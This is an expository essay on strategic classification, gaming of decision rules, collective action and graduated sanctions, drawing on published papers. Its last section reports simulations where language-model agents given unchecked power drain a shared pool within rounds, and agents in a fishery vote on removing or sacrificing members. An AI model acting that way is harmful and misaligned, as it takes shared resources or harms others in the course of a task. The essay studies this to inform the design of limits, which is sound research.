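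Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of this cost over all qualified people the social burden of a classifier $f$:

$$B(f)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\min_{y:\,f(y)=1} c(x,y)\;\Big|\;x\text{ is qualified}\Bigr]$$

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the qualified applicants score below 0.8. These applicants need to spend 0.5 on average, so the burden averaged over all qualified applicants is 0.25.

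| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted, as a share of all applicants | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.25 |

Moving to 0.7 removes half of the errors for a quarter of the full burden. Milli and colleagues prove that whenever it takes people more effort or money to look more likely to be qualified, any classifier that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary one also has a higher social burden. The most accurate classifier has the highest burden of any worth considering. They argue that most designers should choose a classifier between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. One of their examples is an organisation that distributes aid after a disaster. People in need may find it very hard to meet a stricter test, but gaming also uses up aid that others need.

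They also suggest raising a threshold gradually, because agents take time to learn. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups for gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A lender that raised its threshold to 0.8 while few applicants were gaming it would make more errors and harm its honest customers.

Social burden can understate that harm because it measures what a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, even if she would never spend it. If only 10% of applicants are willing to game, then at a threshold of 0.8 most qualified people below the line submit their true scores and are refused a loan worth 1 to them. The average loss for a qualified applicant is 0.475, nearly twice the social burden. Milli and colleagues chose their measure because it requires no assumptions about how people respond. That is sensible for comparing classifiers, but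 a designer who knows that few people game should also count the rejections.

### Groups with different costs

Gaming often costs some people less than others. Suppose raising a score still costs group A 5 per unit but costs group B 10, perhaps because fewer of its members have friends with money to lend. The groups are equally large and have the same distribution of true scores. A threshold of 0.8 admits exactly the qualified members of group A, but members of group B can raise their scores by only 0.1, so the threshold excludes those with true scores between 0.6 and 0.7, who are qualified. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 corrects this for group B but admits members of group A with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6, who are unqualified.

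At any threshold between the two, the lender makes both kinds of error, which always total 5% of applicants. These thresholds are equally accurate, so the lender's choice only determines who gains or loses by its mistakes. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that errors always divide between the groups this way in their model. A sensible designer who must apply one rule to everyone wrongly accepts only members of the group with lower gaming costs and wrongly rejects only members of the other. If gaming becomes steadily more expensive at higher scores, the most accurate threshold in their simplest case is the strictest one such a designer would choose, which puts all the errors on the disadvantaged group.

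The burden on qualified people is unequal too. At 0.7 it is 0.06 for group A and 0.125 for group B. At 0.8 it is 0.25 and 0.5, so the gap quadruples. Milli and colleagues show that a gap can also grow when costs are equal, if qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. They found such a difference in 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They assumed the cost of raising a score, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

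Subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can make everyone except the designer worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the designer first sets a threshold of about 0.40, which classifies everyone in group B correctly. It then pays 44% of group B's costs and raises the threshold to about 0.55, because the group can now reach higher scores. Some qualified members of group B are now rejected, and the others who game their scores pay more than before despite the subsidy. Group A is also worse off. Not every subsidy has this effect, and Hu and colleagues say a designer can prevent it by continuing to classify people as it did before.

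They also find cases in which both groups and the designer would prefer that nobody could game the policy. This is a good argument for patches that remove the opportunity, such as using the monthly average balance, over thresholds that assume everyone will game the policy.

### Letting chance decide borderline cases

Randomising can reduce gaming in lending, as it can in games, if the chance of acceptance rises slowly enough with the score. Suppose the lender rejects everyone below 0.5, accepts everyone from 0.7 up, and in between accepts people with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Raising a score by 0.01 then increases the chance of acceptance by five percentage points. That increase is worth 0.05 to the applicant, which equals the cost of raising the score, so nobody gains by gaming. With a slightly gentler slope, applicants would lose by it.

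The lender wrongly accepts 2.5% of applicants and wrongly rejects another 2.5%. That is half as many errors as a fixed threshold of 0.7 makes when everyone games, and qualified people lose the same amount on average. Members of group B are no longer at a disadvantage, because no one benefits from gaming.

However, two people with the same score of 0.65 can get different answers purely by luck, which many would consider unfair in a loan decision. The lottery also fails if people can keep applying. Someone with a score of 0.55 has a 25% chance each time, so they have a 94% chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts. The lender should therefore draw once for each person and keep the result. If a new service makes gaming cheaper, the lender will need a gentler slope, which means more errors.

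Keeping the rule secret also makes its results uncertain, and even while the secret lasts, honest applicants cannot find out what they should improve.

### Rewarding improvement

So far, we have assumed that all the effort people put into passing is wasted. If the policy led them to acquire the quality it is meant to reward, the designer would have much less reason to block their adaptation. Milli and colleagues say that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the classifier also helps unqualified people improve.

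Whether a rule can encourage real improvement depends on what else people could do with the same effort. Suppose an hour of overtime permanently pays off $20 of card debt, while an hour spent arranging a loan from a friend lowers the balance by $200 for one day. If the lender checks the balance only on statement day, borrowing is ten times as effective, and a larger reward for low balances won't change that. If the lender averages the balance over 30 days, the friend's loan lowers the average by less than $7, so overtime becomes the better choice.

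Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). If people can always improve their features by moving effort away from what the designer wants, no decision rule based on those features will produce the desired effort. The designer has to measure something else or make gaming harder.

The size of the reward also matters less than one might expect. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) notes that agents in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model always try to raise their scores, whereas people facing a pass mark make only enough effort to have a reasonable chance of passing. A lender that wants borrowers to keep reducing their debt might do better with an interest rate that falls as the debt does. The paper also allows for agents who don't fully understand the classifier or what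 causes what. They may spend their effort on the wrong thing even when they want to improve.

The designer may not understand the causes either. Perhaps people with low balances repay more often only because they tend to have steady jobs. Paying off a card to qualify would then do little to improve an applicant's chance of repaying. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* proves that designing classifiers that encourage improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. Rewarding adaptation is therefore better than blocking it when the designer has good evidence that the rewarded change causes the desired outcome, and when faking the change would be harder than making it. Without that evidence, the designer may only replace one kind of gaming with another that looks more legitimate.

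### When agents act together for a reason

A designer who calls something an exploit is usually also a party to the dispute. In the airport example, when the drivers log off together to raise the fare, the 12 passengers pay $120 more in total, and all of it goes to the drivers if no passenger gives up and the company takes no share. Whether this is wrong depends partly on whether the $12 each driver could expect before was fair pay for waiting, which a measure of exploitability can't show.

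Researchers who study such behaviour from the agents' side call it algorithmic collective action. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits the formal definition to a 2023 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who describe users coordinating to steer a learning system towards a shared goal. Related work treats people's data as leverage, which they can use by withholding or changing the data. Such tactics are easiest to defend when individuals have no other way to influence a policy that affects them, and when they don't just shift the harm to someone weaker.

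Collective action is also less of a threat than a designer might fear. Each member would prefer the others to make the effort, like a driver who secretly stays logged in while the rest log off. Groups may also want different things. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that results depend on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree.

The designer could make logging off useless by basing fares on how many drivers were present over the past half-hour. That would protect passengers but take away the drivers' bargaining power. A company that makes this change should at least give drivers another way to contest their pay, and someone other than the company should probably judge whether the result is fair.

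### Sanctions and the base rate

Sanctions promise to spare the innocent, since they apply only to agents the designer suspects. How well they do this depends on how rare exploiters are. Suppose 500 of 100,000 agents are exploiters, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising false alarms on 2% of everyone else:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 500 | 475 |
| Others | 99,500 | 1,990 |

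Of the 2,465 flagged agents, 81% are innocent. If the designer excludes every flagged agent, it removes about 4.2 innocent agents for each exploiter. Exclusion is worthwhile only if removing one exploiter prevents more than 4.2 times the harm caused by excluding one innocent agent.

A reversible response, such as a three-day hold on payments, can harm innocent agents much less than exclusion. Suppose the detector flags 1,990 innocent agents, and exclusion costs each of them $500 while a hold costs $5. Excluding everyone flagged then costs innocent agents $995,000, while holding payments costs them $9,950. The hold also gives the designer time to check individual records.

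The designer can also wait for repeated evidence. Suppose the detector runs once a month and its errors are independent. The designer warns agents after one flag, limits them after two in a row, suspends them after three and bans them after four:

| Step | Exploiters who reach it | Innocent agents who reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 475 | 1,990 |
| Limit | 451 | 40 |
| Suspension | 429 | 1 |
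| Ban | 407 | Practically none |

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, recommended penalties that escalate in this way. Graduated sanctions are the fifth of her design principles. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites her 1990 work for the claim that they are among the best predictors of whether a community sustains its resource.

The ladder works so well here because the false alarms are independent, and in a real population many wouldn't be. A shift worker who trades at odd hours will look odd every month. If 100 innocent agents have habits that the detector mistakes for exploitation 95% of the time, the ladder will ban 81 of them within four months. Repeated checks remove mistakes due to luck, but someone has to hear appeals to correct those caused by a lasting habit. The designer can also learn from appeals what its false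 alarms have in common. Some innocent people won't know how to appeal or will just leave, so the designer should also review a random sample of cases in which nobody appealed.

Records need to expire as well. If the designer counts flags over an agent's whole history instead of requiring them in a row, an innocent agent has about a 22% chance of collecting four in ten years. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a formal example of graduated sanctions with forgiveness. Two players repeatedly play a game in which each does better by betraying the other. Each player has a counter that rises with every betrayal, and the penalty grows with the counter. The counter also falls over time, so an early mistake doesn't count forever. The example shows how such a rule changes the incentives, but doesn't test it on people or AI agents.

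### Exploiters who act before the ladder does

Slow escalation is a poor defence against fast exploiters. The Peraire-Bueno brothers took about $25 million in some 12 seconds, and a designer who escalates penalties monthly would have warned them only afterwards. An exploiter who takes $100 a day would have about $12,000 before being banned. A program that opens a new account after each warning would never face more than a first warning.

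*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for shared knowledge bases that AI agents edit, addresses part of this problem with sanctions that serve two purposes. The sanctions escalate from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. They deter agents that can learn from a penalty or whose operators respond to one. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions can't learn from a warning, so for such agents the sanctions serve to contain harm, for example by slowing it with a rate limit. The design also limits newcomers' influence, so that an exploiter gains less by opening many accounts.

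A designer can also impose the containment before any flag, by capping what each account may withdraw in a day. The cap limits the damage from an exploit that nobody has discovered yet. If only 1% of innocent agents reach the cap, it delays about 1,000 of them, half as many as the detector flags, without accusing any of them. A slow ladder is then much safer, because an exploiter can take only a limited amount while climbing it. The cap should apply to related accounts together where the designer can identify them. It should also not encourage agents to rush to act before it takes effect, as some trading halts may have done.

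### Tests on AI agents

Some experimental evidence supports caps. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* simulates societies of language-model agents in which one powerful agent can take money from a shared pool. A "king" can take whatever is left, while a "boss" can take at most $30 a round. When GPT-5 or Llama-3.3-70B was king, the pool collapsed within two to four rounds. With the cap, the pool lasted all 12 rounds under GPT-5 and more than three times as long under Llama.

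The paper compares this cap to one of Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but the comparison is loose. The cap was fixed from the start and didn't respond to offences or escalate. It also didn't change what the agents wanted, as the paper says. The result is therefore evidence for limiting agents, but it shows very little about whether warnings and penalties would teach them restraint. Earlier evidence on that point is discouraging, since language models cooperated slightly less in the sharing game when punishment was an option.

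Silently expelling suspects worked well in the chess experiment, but every group had an imposter, so imposters were far more common than in most populations.

A designer could also let agents choose their own sanctions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives five language-model agents a shared fishery and lets them vote on laws that the simulation carries out. The laws can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or remove a member. In the hardest version, the fishery can't support all five agents through fishing alone. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but voted those laws down.

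In some cases the agents sacrificed others or themselves while voicing ethical concerns, and the researchers could steer this tendency. A population's willingness to exclude its members may therefore depend heavily on how the agents are set up. In the hardest version, a member can also be removed even if no one has broken a rule. A designer who lets the agents exclude members would need to restrict this power to proven offences, or the group might use it on whichever member it could most easily do without.
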